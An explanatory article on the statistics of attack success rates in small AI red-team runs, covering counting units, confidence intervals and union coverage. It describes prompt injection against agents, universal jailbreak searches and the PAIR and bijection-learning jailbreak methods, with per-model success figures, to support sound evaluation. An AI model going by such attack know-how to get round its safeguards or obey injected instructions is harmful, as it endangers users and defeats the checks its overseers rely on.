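# Reading attack success rates from small red-team runs

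## What a red-team run counts and what its percentage claims

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes an organised search for flaws and weaknesses, which testers often carry out in a controlled setting with the system's developers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, describes testers trying to go beyond safety benchmarks for models and imitate real attacks on whole products.

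Red-teaming has traditionally produced a collection of examples, each pairing a request the system should have refused with the answer it gave. Increasingly, it produces a percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Microsoft, notes that people now use this rate to argue that one system is more vulnerable than another, that a fix has worked, or that one method of attack works better than others. The paper argues that the rate often fails to support such conclusions.

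The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of things the testers tried. In a small run, they may try six things per attack method. With so few results, it matters a good deal exactly what the testers counted and what someone wants to use the fraction to prove.

### Attempts and objectives

A run is one red-team exercise against one target system. The testers start with a list of objectives, which are harmful requests or goals they try to get the system to fulfil, such as help with building a phishing website. They also have several strategies, or ways of presenting an objective to the system, and they apply each strategy to several objectives. An attempt is one try of one strategy on one objective. A judge, who may be a person or a program, decides whether the attempt succeeded.

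Commercial tools use nearly the same vocabulary. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, which automates such runs, has a set of "attack objectives" for each category of risk, applies "attack strategies" to them, and scores each pair of attack and response. Microsoft warns that the generative models that do the scoring can count failed attacks as successes, and advises customers to review the results before acting on them.

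The following table shows the results of an invented red-team run, in which each of five strategies (A to E) was tried once against each of six objectives. A tick marks a success and a dash marks a failure.

| Strategy (invented data) | Obj. 1 | Obj. 2 | Obj. 3 | Obj. 4 | Obj. 5 | Obj. 6 | Strategy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 4/6 (67%) |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | – | 2/6 (33%) |
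| C | – | – | – | – | ✓ | – | 1/6 (17%) |
| D | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | 2/6 (33%) |
| E | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0/6 (0%) |
| All strategies | 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 9/30 (30%) |

The right-hand column gives the success rate for each strategy, and the bottom corner gives the overall rate for all thirty attempts, of which nine succeeded, or 30%. Reading the table by column shows that at least one strategy succeeded on five of the six objectives, or 83%. Both figures are correct, but the 30% is a share of attempts, while the 83% is the share of harmful objectives that an attacker achieved by trying all five strategies. If a headline gives "an attack success rate of 30%" or "of 83%" without naming the unit, readers have to guess whether it counts attempts or objectives.

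Published definitions differ on whether the rate counts attempts or objectives. Microsoft's tool divides successful attacks by total attacks, so it counts attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a study of methods for getting models to answer requests they would normally refuse, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give a common formula that counts an objective as a success if any response to it passes the judge. They stress that the result is a fraction of objectives, not responses. Chouldechova and colleagues go further and call the name "attack success rate" (ASR) misleading, since it suggests a share of attacks when the rates reflect a share of goals. That seems too sweeping, because their own introduction describes the ASR as the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful, and some developers publish rates per attempt.

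Anthropic reports both the rate per attempt and the rate per scenario in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanied the model's release. The card describes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, with each scenario counting as an objective. With the model's extended reasoning switched on and no additional safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker got through at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In a companion test on computer use, with 14 scenarios, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario. The rates per attempt are almost the same, even though about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios in the coding test and about 15 fell in one scenario in the computer-use test.

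In the invented table, strategy A made one attempt per objective, so its success rate is 4/6 whether testers count attempts or objectives. The two rates can differ when testers pool strategies or try the same objective again.

The success rate also depends on what goes into the denominator. Nguyen and colleagues got an average of 68.3% for eight attack methods over three models, using a judge that only checked for refusal phrases. Adding the plain requests, sent without any attack, as a ninth row lowered the average to 62.1%, even though the models and their responses were the same.

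### What the table can support

A reader might conclude from the table that a failure exists, that these thirty attempts had certain results, or that one strategy or system is better than another. These claims need very different amounts of evidence, and people go from making one to making another without noticing.

The easiest claim to establish is that a failure exists. Strategy C succeeded on objective 5 once. If that success is genuine, the system can fail in this way, regardless of the sample size or how many other attacks were unsuccessful. Somebody should read the response to check that it was judged correctly, because the claim depends on that one judgment. Unsuccessful attacks don't establish that an attack can never succeed. Strategy E failed six times and five strategies failed on objective 6, but E could still work and objective 6 may not be safe.

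Much red teaming needs nothing more than this. Chouldechova and colleagues say their criticism does not apply to red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" by turning up valuable examples and unforeseen problems. Some red teaming cannot yield a measurement, they write, and some of it should not. The habits that help a team find failures also tend to make its success rate less meaningful. It makes sense for a team looking for failures to drop strategy E after two failed tries and spend the afternoon on variations of A, but the success rate then depends heavily on how the team spent its time. This is a problem only if someone reports the rate.

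The next step up is a description, such as "strategy A succeeded on four of the six objectives, and B on two." This is true of the run as long as the testers counted properly and state what they counted. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately claim no more than this. Even though they tested each attack on 50 requests per model, they report their rates as observations and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant, because they did not repeat the complete experiment to see how much the results would vary. They advise treating differences between rates as descriptive when that kind of evidence is missing. They say a success shows that a vulnerability exists, but not how consistently the attack works across requests and models or how much effort it takes.

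A change from past to present tense can signal a move from description to inference. "A succeeded more often than B" describes the run, but "A is more effective than B" is an inference, as are "the system resists strategy E" and "the new version is safer than the old one". These inferences predict the results of attempts that nobody has made yet. Most people who ask for an attack success rate want a claim of this kind, and it is the only one of the three kinds that the table may be too small to support.

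### From an observed rate to an underlying rate

To show what an inference involves, Chouldechova and colleagues compare an imaginary red-team test with an imaginary clinical trial. In the red-team test, a new attack method scores 0.65 and an existing one 0.40. In the trial, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on standard care. The new treatment had the higher survival rate among the trial's patients, but doctors want to know about patients who were not in the trial. For that purpose, the two observed rates are estimates of the survival rates that the treatments would produce across the whole population of such patients, which nobody observes directly. Chouldechova and colleagues say that, at a minimum, one would want a statistical test before concluding that those underlying rates differ.

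Even a well-established difference in survival would not by itself make the new treatment "superior", because it might have worse side effects or cost so much that few patients could get it. The paper calls a claim of superiority evaluative, because it adds to the inference a judgment that the measured quantity is the right yardstick. Similarly, in a red-team run, strategy A might succeed twice as often as strategy B and still be less worrying, if A takes an expert several hours and anyone can carry out B in a minute.

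So an observed rate such as 4/6 estimates an underlying rate, the long-run probability of success. (Statisticians call the quantity behind an estimate the estimand.) In the paper's framework three things fix that rate, and together they make up what the authors call a probabilistic threat model:

- a success criterion *s*, which lays down exactly which responses count as the undesirable behaviour;
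- a distribution of objectives *D*, the wider population of harmful requests from which the tested ones should come;
- the conditions of attack *C*, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

For one strategy with one attempt per objective, the underlying rate is

α = Pr( *s*(*R*, *P*) = 1 ),

where *P* is an objective drawn from *D* and *R* is the system's response when the attacker applies the strategy to *P* under the conditions *C*. The observed rate replaces each ideal part with something the testers have to hand. The six objectives on the list stand in for the distribution, and the judge's verdict stands in for the criterion. For strategy A the estimate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/6.

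Changing the success criterion, the population of objectives or the test conditions changes α, even if the table's layout stays the same. A criterion that counts any answer short of a refusal as success gives a different rate from one that requires usable harmful content. Objectives that testers copied from records of real misuse belong to a different population from those they chose because the last version of the system failed on them. When Anthropic added detectors that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions, the rate in its coding test fell from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded fell from 13 to 4. The rate also depends on how testers combine several attempts on one objective into a single verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled many responses to the same request and showed that this choice alone can change a rate substantially.

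Readers perhaps most easily overlook the distribution of objectives. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of a publication on the statistics of AI evaluation, separates a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. In the invented run, the corresponding rates are how often strategy A would succeed if the testers tried the same six objectives repeatedly, and how often it would succeed on objectives of this sort in general. The second rate is more uncertain, because another six objectives might have been easier or harder. In NIST's comparison, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population of questions. Somebody has to decide which rate to estimate before calculating an interval to show how much uncertainty six results carry.

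### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates, and argue that a comparison that meets both is meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying rates must mean the same thing, or at least be quantities that it makes sense to compare. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it enrolled. The researchers think this kind of mistake is unlikely in medicine and common in red teaming.

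In the invented table, A and B were each tried once on the same six objectives. Their rates would still not be comparable if the testers had spent a week refining A on those objectives and had taken B unchanged from someone else's work. In that case, 4/6 would estimate A's success on objectives its makers had practised on, while 2/6 would estimate B's success on objectives new to it. The paper lists this as one way in which rates with the same name differ. It describes a related problem with comparing kinds of harm. If a system complies with more requests about adult content than about hate speech, the adult-content requests may have been milder. The paper compares this to setting a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in the other. Comparing the rates becomes reasonable if each set of requests reflects what users of a deployed system ask, because the rates then describe how the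 system behaves in use.

Their other requirement is measurement validity, which means that the observed rates must measure the underlying rates they are supposed to estimate. A judge that errs more often on one system's responses than on another's can make two equally safe systems look different. Another problem is that the listed objectives may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined ten prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to violate providers' rules on political activities. The earlier study had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, Chouldechova and colleagues found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that a system could answer without breaking any rule. Others might sort the borderline cases differently. Still, if most of the "harmful" requests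 are borderline or permitted, a high success rate is weak evidence about safety.

Using the same procedure twice does not guarantee validity either. If developers trained a new version of a system on the test questions, repeating the old test no longer measures what it did before, even though the testers changed nothing. A criterion can also be precise but poor. The paper gives the example of a rule that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any judge could apply this rule without error, but it has nothing to do with safety.

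For this reason the paper focuses mainly on bias and systematic mismeasurement, and less on sampling variation, the scatter that comes from trying only some of the possible attempts. Readers of small runs have to worry about both. Six results per strategy leave plenty of room for chance, which more attempts would reduce, but more attempts would not fix an objective that was harmless from the start. Such faults are also hard to correct later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their ASR ambiguously, and that correcting a rate afterward is often infeasible unless the testers logged their data in very fine detail. To remove a bad objective or overrule the judge and recount, a reader would need the thirty cells of the invented table and the responses behind them, not just the "30%".

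## How much six results say about one strategy

Even if every objective on the list is harmful, the judge makes no mistakes, and everyone agrees on what counts as a success, Strategy A's 4/6 is an uncertain estimate of its underlying rate. With six results, the observed rate can only be 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100%, so one more success raises it by about 17 percentage points.

Analysts usually express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range made by a method that covers the underlying rate in about 95% of repeated runs. With thousands of results, the various methods give such similar intervals that the choice between them doesn't matter, but with six results, one of the most popular methods gives nonsense.

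### The binomial model

All the methods below start from the same model, which treats each attempt as the toss of a biased coin. The coin lands on "success" with probability α, the underlying rate. If the testers make *n* attempts, the probability of exactly *k* successes is

Pr(*k* successes) = C(*n*, *k*) × αᵏ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* attempts succeed. For four successes in six attempts there are 15 ways.

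If A's underlying rate were exactly two thirds, the formula gives a 33% chance of seeing 4/6, so about two runs in three would show a different result. Other underlying rates can also produce 4/6, with a chance of 23% if the rate is 50%, 10% if it is 90%, and 6% if it is 30%. Seeing 4/6 alone gives no strong reason to dismiss any of these rates, except perhaps 30%.

The model assumes that the testers fixed the number of attempts in advance, that each attempt either succeeds or fails, that each has the same probability of success, and that the attempts are independent. A team that keeps trying a strategy until it works breaks the first assumption.

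The assumption of equal probability holds if the testers draw their objectives at random from a wider population, even though some objectives are easier than others. Before the draw, each attempt has the same chance of success, which is the average over all the objectives that might come up. The assumption fails if the question is only about these six objectives. If A always works on objectives 1 to 4 and never on 5 and 6, every repeat of the run would give 4/6, whereas the binomial model predicts a lot of scatter. Differences in difficulty within a fixed list always make the results vary less than the binomial model predicts, so a binomial interval is too wide for the fixed list and about right for the population.

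Most testers write objectives or pick them by hand instead of drawing them at random. The interval then describes the uncertainty that random drawing would have left, which is probably less than the full uncertainty. The results can also fail to be independent, most obviously when several come from the same objective.

### Four intervals for strategy A

The textbook method, which statisticians call the Wald interval or normal approximation, relies on the central limit theorem. According to this theorem, the average of many independent results follows roughly a bell-shaped normal curve. With observed rate *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the number of standard deviations on either side of the centre that takes in 95% of a normal curve, the interval is

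*p* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ).

For strategy A, the square root is √(0.667 × 0.333/6) = 0.192, and 1.96 times this is 0.377, so the interval runs from 29% to 104%. One could cut the interval off at 100%, but the impossible upper limit is a sign that a symmetrical bell curve describes six results poorly.

*VoLo* (2026), a robotics paper that has the same problem with its robot trials, uses the common rule of thumb of distrusting the normal approximation unless *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) is at least 5. For Strategy A, the value is 1.3. The value is highest at an observed rate of 50%, where six results give 1.5 and it takes 20 to reach 5.

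The Wilson interval also uses a normal curve, but it uses it more carefully. The textbook method works out the scatter as if the observed rate were the true one. Edwin Wilson's method, from 1927, goes through the candidate values of the underlying rate and asks of each whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error calculated from the candidate. The values that pass make up the interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, derive it by solving the resulting quadratic equation, which gives

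( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ).

For A, the interval is 30% to 90%. If the underlying rate were 30%, the standard error for six results would be √(0.3 × 0.7/6) = 0.187, and 1.96 standard errors would be 0.367. Adding that to 0.30 gives 0.667, which is A's observed rate, so 30% is barely compatible with the testers' results. The interval is centred on 60% rather than the observed 67% because the formula pulls the estimate towards one half, which keeps the interval from running past 0% or 100%.

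The Clopper-Pearson interval drops the normal curve and uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower end is the rate at which four or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would. In symbols, the ends *L* and *U* satisfy

Pr(*k* or more successes, if α = *L*) = 0.025 and Pr(*k* or fewer successes, if α = *U*) = 0.025.

For A, *L* is 22% and *U* is 96%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method's intervals are guaranteed to cover the true rate at least as often as promised, but are wider than they need to be.

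The fourth method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about α before seeing any results, and updates it to a posterior, which expresses what to believe afterward. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the posterior has a convenient form:

α, given the results, follows a Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1) distribution.

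The Beta distribution is a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. A's posterior is Beta(5, 3), and cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves a range of 29% to 90%. The uniform prior acts like two extra results, one success and one failure, so the posterior's average is 5/8, or 62.5%.

The Bayesian interval (a "credible interval") has a different meaning from the other three, which are confidence intervals. Given the prior and the results, it contains α with 95% probability. For a confidence interval, 95% means that if people repeated the run many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain α. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals. With a uniform prior and strategy A's results, this misreading does little practical harm because the Wilson and Bayesian intervals are nearly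 the same.

The next table gives all four intervals for each observed rate in the invented run.

| Method | A: 4/6 | B and D: 2/6 | C: 1/6 | E: 0/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 29% to 104% | −4% to 71% | −13% to 46% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 30% to 90% | 10% to 70% | 3% to 56% | 0% to 39% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 22% to 96% | 4% to 78% | 0.4% to 64% | 0% to 46% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 29% to 90% | 10% to 71% | 4% to 58% | 0.4% to 41% |

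By any sensible method, the most successful strategy in the run could have an underlying success rate anywhere from under a third to about nine tenths. Strategy C, which succeeded once, could work more than half the time.

Pooling all thirty attempts gives 9/30, with a Wilson interval of 17% to 48%. This interval is about half as wide as A's, but it estimates the average rate for a particular mixture of five strategies, and it treats the thirty attempts as independent even though they share six objectives.

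### When nothing succeeds

Strategy E failed on all six objectives. The normal approximation handles this case worst, because with *p* = 0 the term under the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, that interval means E can never work. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents that operate computers, recommends Wilson intervals partly to avoid this problem. The problem matters in red teaming because rates near 0% or 100% are common. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of randomness in jailbreak results, uses Wilson intervals for the same reason, even though each of its attack success rates is based on 5,000 results.

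For zero successes, the Wilson formula simplifies to an upper limit of *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which for six attempts is 3.84/9.84, or 39%. The Clopper-Pearson limit is 46%. Both limits are high because a strategy that sometimes works can easily fail six times in a row. This happens 53% of the time (0.9⁶) for a strategy that succeeds one time in ten, 26% of the time for one that succeeds one time in five, and 9% of the time for one that succeeds one time in three.

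The same arithmetic gives a well-known shortcut. If the underlying rate is α, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − α)ⁿ. To find the largest rate that a run of failures leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − α)ⁿ = 0.05, so α = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Taking logarithms of the first equation gives *n* × ln(1 − α) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When α is small, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, so α ≈ 2.996/*n*, or roughly 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the underlying success rate at about 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes.

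At *n* = 6 the rule gives 50%, while the exact equation gives 39%. They differ because the rule approximates a logarithm, and the approximation is poor for rates as large as 39%. After three failures the rule gives 100%, which rules nothing out. After thirty it gives 10%, close to the exact 9.5%. The error is always on the cautious side, since 3/*n* is higher than the exact bound.

The exact 39% is lower than the Clopper-Pearson 46% because, like the rule of three, it puts the whole permitted 5% error at the upper end of the interval. Clopper-Pearson allows 2.5% at each end, even though the lower end is always 0% when there are zero successes. Either limit is legitimate if the analyst says which it is. The Wilson limit is also 39%, but this is a coincidence.

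### A thousand attacks without a success

A larger test by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, also produced zeros. In July 2026 its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that they ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks against the flagship models of four companies. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

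Each result here is a whole attack, not a single attempt. The testers counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 objectives in one of five domains, such as biological or cyber threats. For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, *n* is 1,000 and *k* is 0. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.30%, and the exact equation gives the same figure to two decimal places. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit is 0.37% and the Wilson limit is 0.38%. So the share of universal jailbreaks is probably below 0.3% or 0.4%, depending on the method. These limits are about a hundredth of the limit for strategy E.

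However, that is a share of a particular population of attacks. Timm and colleagues built their attacks by combining 67 components, most of which they adapted from public sources. They spread the sample evenly over 23 core strategies and chose the additions to each at random. The bound covers other attacks drawn from the same pool in the same way, but not attacks that use other components or "dynamic" attacks, which adapt to the model's responses and which the testers left for later versions.

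Even within the pool, a small share can be a large number, because the pool contains more than 100 million valid combinations. If each were equally likely to be sampled and 0.3% were universal jailbreaks, there would be more than 300,000 of them, and a sample of 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of missing them all.

The results for the weaker models show how much the success rate depends on which population of attacks is sampled. An experienced red-teamer also assembled 500 attacks by hand from the same components. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The interval around the random rate for Grok is tight (5.0% to 8.0% by Wilson's method), but a reader could have inferred almost nothing from it about what an expert could do with the same components. The expert's attacks also produced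 no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring in a way that the random search is not, but it is harder to turn into a statistical bound, because one person's choices are not a random sample, except perhaps of the further choices that person would make.

The testers first tried each attack on eight objectives per domain and dropped it from a domain unless it succeeded on at least four. On the binomial model, an attack with an underlying rate of 75% would fail this screen only 2.7% of the time, so the screen hardly weakens the bound. Eight results are enough to rule out very weak attacks but not to identify good ones, since an attack with an underlying rate of 30% would pass 19% of the time. The testers therefore retried the survivors on 24 further objectives, then ran the remaining attacks on all 72.

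Timm and colleagues also estimate a cost from the zero successes they observed. They replace the zero with about three, the rule-of-three figure, and estimate with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for either model, if one exists. This figure is better read as a lower bound on the average cost of a random search. If the share of universal jailbreaks were at the 0.3% bound, a random searcher would need about 330 tries on average, but would have an even chance of success within about 230 and could succeed on the first. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is more careful on the general point, saying that the result "is not a certificate of safety."

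### How often the intervals are right

About 95% of the intervals made by a 95% interval method should contain the underlying rate. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by simulation, because the underlying rates of real systems are unknown. Their paper is about language model evaluations in general, which often score each answer as right or wrong, but red-team results scored as success or failure have the same mathematical form.

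The simulation used 100 underlying rates drawn at random, with every rate between 0% and 100% equally likely. For each rate, it generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 results), or 80,000 datasets in total. It then calculated intervals for every dataset by several methods and counted how many contained the rate that had generated the data. Repeating the exercise five times with different random numbers barely changed the coverage figures.

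Normal-approximation intervals contained the true rate too rarely at all the small sample sizes. Even with 100 results, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% coverage even in the smallest datasets, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide and so contained the true rate more than 95% of the time.

The bootstrap, a popular general-purpose method, also failed. It imitates repeated runs by drawing new datasets from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of the resulting rates as the interval. It failed because a few results are too little to draw from, even though Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 datasets each time. Every dataset drawn from strategy E's six failures contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval has zero width, as the normal one does. For strategy A, the bootstrap interval is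 33% to 100%.

The drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is an average over all underlying rates, and a good part of it comes from the extremes. When every rate is equally likely, every count of successes from 0 to 100 is equally likely too. Two of those 101 counts, 0 and 100, produce zero-width intervals that are certain to miss the true rate, which lowers coverage by about 2 percentage points. At this sample size, the drop would be smaller if the rates were always near 50%.

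Six results allow only seven possible counts, and the two extreme ones make up 29% of cases. A direct calculation, averaging over all underlying rates in the same way, shows that normal-approximation intervals cover the true rate 68% of the time at *n* = 6, so an interval labelled "95%" would miss it about one time in three. Wilson intervals cover it 95% of the time and Clopper-Pearson intervals 99%.

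A 95% Wilson interval can have good coverage on average but fall well short of 95% at particular rates. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* recommends it as close to its nominal coverage even with three results and rates near 0% or 100%, but that overstates its coverage at some low rates. If a strategy's underlying rate is 3%, six attempts will probably all fail, and the Wilson interval of 0% to 39% will contain the true rate. But if the strategy succeeds even once, the interval will start at 3.01% or higher and miss the true rate. The coverage at this rate is therefore the chance of six failures, 0.97⁶, or 83%. Clopper-Pearson intervals have at least 95% coverage at every rate, which is a reason to accept their extra width when an interval is meant as a guarantee.

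For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, both of which take a line or two of code in standard software. They accept that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but see little reason to use it, since the alternatives are just as easy and no worse with large samples. They decline to name a sample size at which the approximation becomes safe, because that depends too much on context. They say they chose the phrase "fewer than a few hundred" data points in the paper's full title to avoid suggesting a sharp cutoff.

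### Does the prior decide the answer?

Bayesian intervals are often criticized for depending on a prior that the analyst has to choose. Bowyer and colleagues reply that a uniform prior lets the results determine the interval, rather than the analyst's expectations about a particular model. They agree that a more informative prior could give tighter intervals, but only if it were accurate. They point out that reliable information for choosing such a prior is usually missing, and that a subjective choice can introduce bias.

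In their simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew the underlying rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right average coverage. They therefore also tested cases where the prior was wrong, drawing rates that clustered around 50%, 83% or 17% while still using the uniform prior to calculate the intervals. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small datasets, though the problem faded fairly quickly as the data grew. Their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal approximation.

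This answers the objection for the uniform prior, but a strong prior can still dominate the result at *n* = 6. Suppose an analyst is confident from experience that strategies like A succeed about 17% of the time, and expresses this as a Beta(20, 100) prior, one of the distributions that Bowyer and colleagues used to generate rates. This prior carries as much weight as 120 earlier results, so it far outweighs the six from the run. Adding A's four successes and two failures gives an interval of about 13% to 26%, which doesn't overlap with the 29% to 90% that the uniform prior gives.

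The uniform prior assumes that, before any testing, a strategy is as likely to succeed more than 90% of the time as less than 10%. Few people would believe this of a well-defended system. After six failures, the prior still gives strategy E an average success rate of 1/8, or 12.5%, which a team with a long record of rates below 1% would reasonably find too high. It is sensible to report the Wilson interval or the uniform-prior interval as a summary of the run alone. Anyone who wants to include outside knowledge can then state the prior they used.

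### How many results a given precision takes

A better method can make an interval more accurate, but narrowing it much takes more results. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which tests AI-generated training set-ups for robots, uses ten trials per task and prints the Wilson interval for every possible count. With 5/10, the interval is 24% to 76%. With 3/6, it would be 19% to 81%, about five points wider at each end. Even with no successes in ten trials, the upper limit is 28%.

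To plan a sample size, one can turn the normal formula around, which is reasonable here because the answers come out large enough for the approximation to work, at least for rates near the middle of the range. If the margin of error is to be *d* on either side, the number of results needed is

*n* = *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50%, so planning for 50% is the cautious choice. A margin of 10 percentage points then takes 3.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 96 results, and a margin of 5 points takes about 385. Because the formula squares the margin, halving it takes four times as many results. At a rate of 50%, six results give a margin of 40 points by this formula, and 24 give a margin of 20 points.

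A rate far from 50% takes fewer results to measure with the same margin, about 81 for 10 points at a rate of 30%. But that margin may be too wide to be useful, as in an estimate of 5% plus or minus 10 points. Measuring a rate of 5% to within 2 points takes about 457 results. When a team expects no successes and wants an upper bound, the exact equation behind the rule of three works better. The one-sided 95% bound falls below 10% after 29 straight failures, below 5% after 59, and below 1% after 299.

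When the aim is to check a rate against a threshold, the sample size needed depends on how close the rate might be to the threshold. In their cost estimates, Timm and colleagues ask how many results an attacker would need to confirm that an attack's rate is above 75%. They allow a 5% chance of accepting an attack whose rate is exactly 75%, and want an 80% chance of recognising one whose rate is 85%, which takes 103 results. If the attack's rate were 80% instead, it would take 441.

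For the invented run, a margin of 10 points on each of the five strategies would require about 480 attempts instead of 30. It would also require 96 objectives instead of six, because results from trying the same six objectives sixteen times each would be much less informative about other objectives than about those six.

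## How the overall percentage hides differences between strategies

The invented run's overall rate of 30% averages five strategy rates that range from 0% to 67%. If the testers make *nᵢ* attempts with strategy *i* and succeed at a rate of *rᵢ*, and *N* is the total number of attempts, then

overall rate = Σ (*nᵢ*/*N*) × *rᵢ*.

The overall percentage weights each strategy by how often the testers tried it. In the invented run, each of the five strategies had six of the thirty attempts, so they count equally, and the overall 30% is the plain average of their success rates (67%, 33%, 17%, 33% and 0%).

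Suppose the testers had favored A and tried it on 24 objectives, succeeding on 16, while each of the other strategies still had six attempts and the same results. The overall rate would be 21/48, or 44%. A reader who saw only that percentage couldn't tell that A's rate was still 67% and the system was as vulnerable as before.

### Three readings of one table

Even with equal numbers of attempts, the right percentage to quote depends on which attacker it is meant to describe. In the invented table, the success rate is 30% overall and 67% for the best strategy, while union coverage, the share of objectives on which at least one strategy succeeds, is 83%.

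The 30% is the chance of success for someone who picks one strategy and one objective at random and tries once. The 67% applies to someone who knows that A is the best strategy and uses only A. It probably overestimates A's underlying rate, because A may have come top partly through luck. The 83% applies to someone who tries all five strategies on every objective. A provider worried about casual misuse might care most about the 30%, but the 83% is closer to the success rate of a determined attacker with time to spare.

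The strategy rates alone don't determine union coverage, because it also depends on how much the strategies' successes overlap. If C had succeeded on objective 1 instead of objective 5, every strategy rate and the overall rate would be the same, but union coverage would fall to 67%. The strategy rates show only that union coverage is at least the highest strategy rate and at most the sum of the rates (or 100%, if the sum is larger).

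Overlap also affects how much each strategy adds to coverage. B and D succeed only on objectives where A also succeeds, so A and C together cover every objective that the five strategies reach. B adds no objectives to that total, even though its success rate is twice that of C, which adds one. A fix that stopped A completely would cut the overall rate from 30% to 17%, but union coverage would fall only from 83% to 67%, because B and D would still succeed on three of A's four objectives.

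### Best, mean and union rates in practice

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) measures all three figures for two published attacks, PAIR and bijection learning. Both attacks have settings that the attacker must choose, and papers often report the success rate for only one configuration. The researchers tried nine configurations of PAIR and 36 of bijection learning on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Each configuration corresponds to a strategy in the invented table.

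They propose two measures to report alongside the success rate. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best configuration with the average one:

VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate.

It is 0 if all configurations do equally well, and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Their other measure is union coverage:

UC = |⋃ᵥ *S*(*v*)| / |*P*|,

where *S*(*v*) is the set of requests on which configuration *v* succeeds and *P* is the set of all the requests. The invented run has a VSM of (67 − 30)/67, or 0.55, and a UC of 83%.

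| Attack and target model | Best | Mean | Union | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.425 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 0.312 |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.803 |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.864 |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.842 |

Union coverage exceeds the best single configuration by 18 to 33 percentage points. The model in the last row looks fairly robust at 17%, but at least one configuration succeeded on 43 of the 100 requests. The PAIR unions cover only the three configurations with the largest number of rounds, one for each prompt template, while the PAIR means cover all nine.

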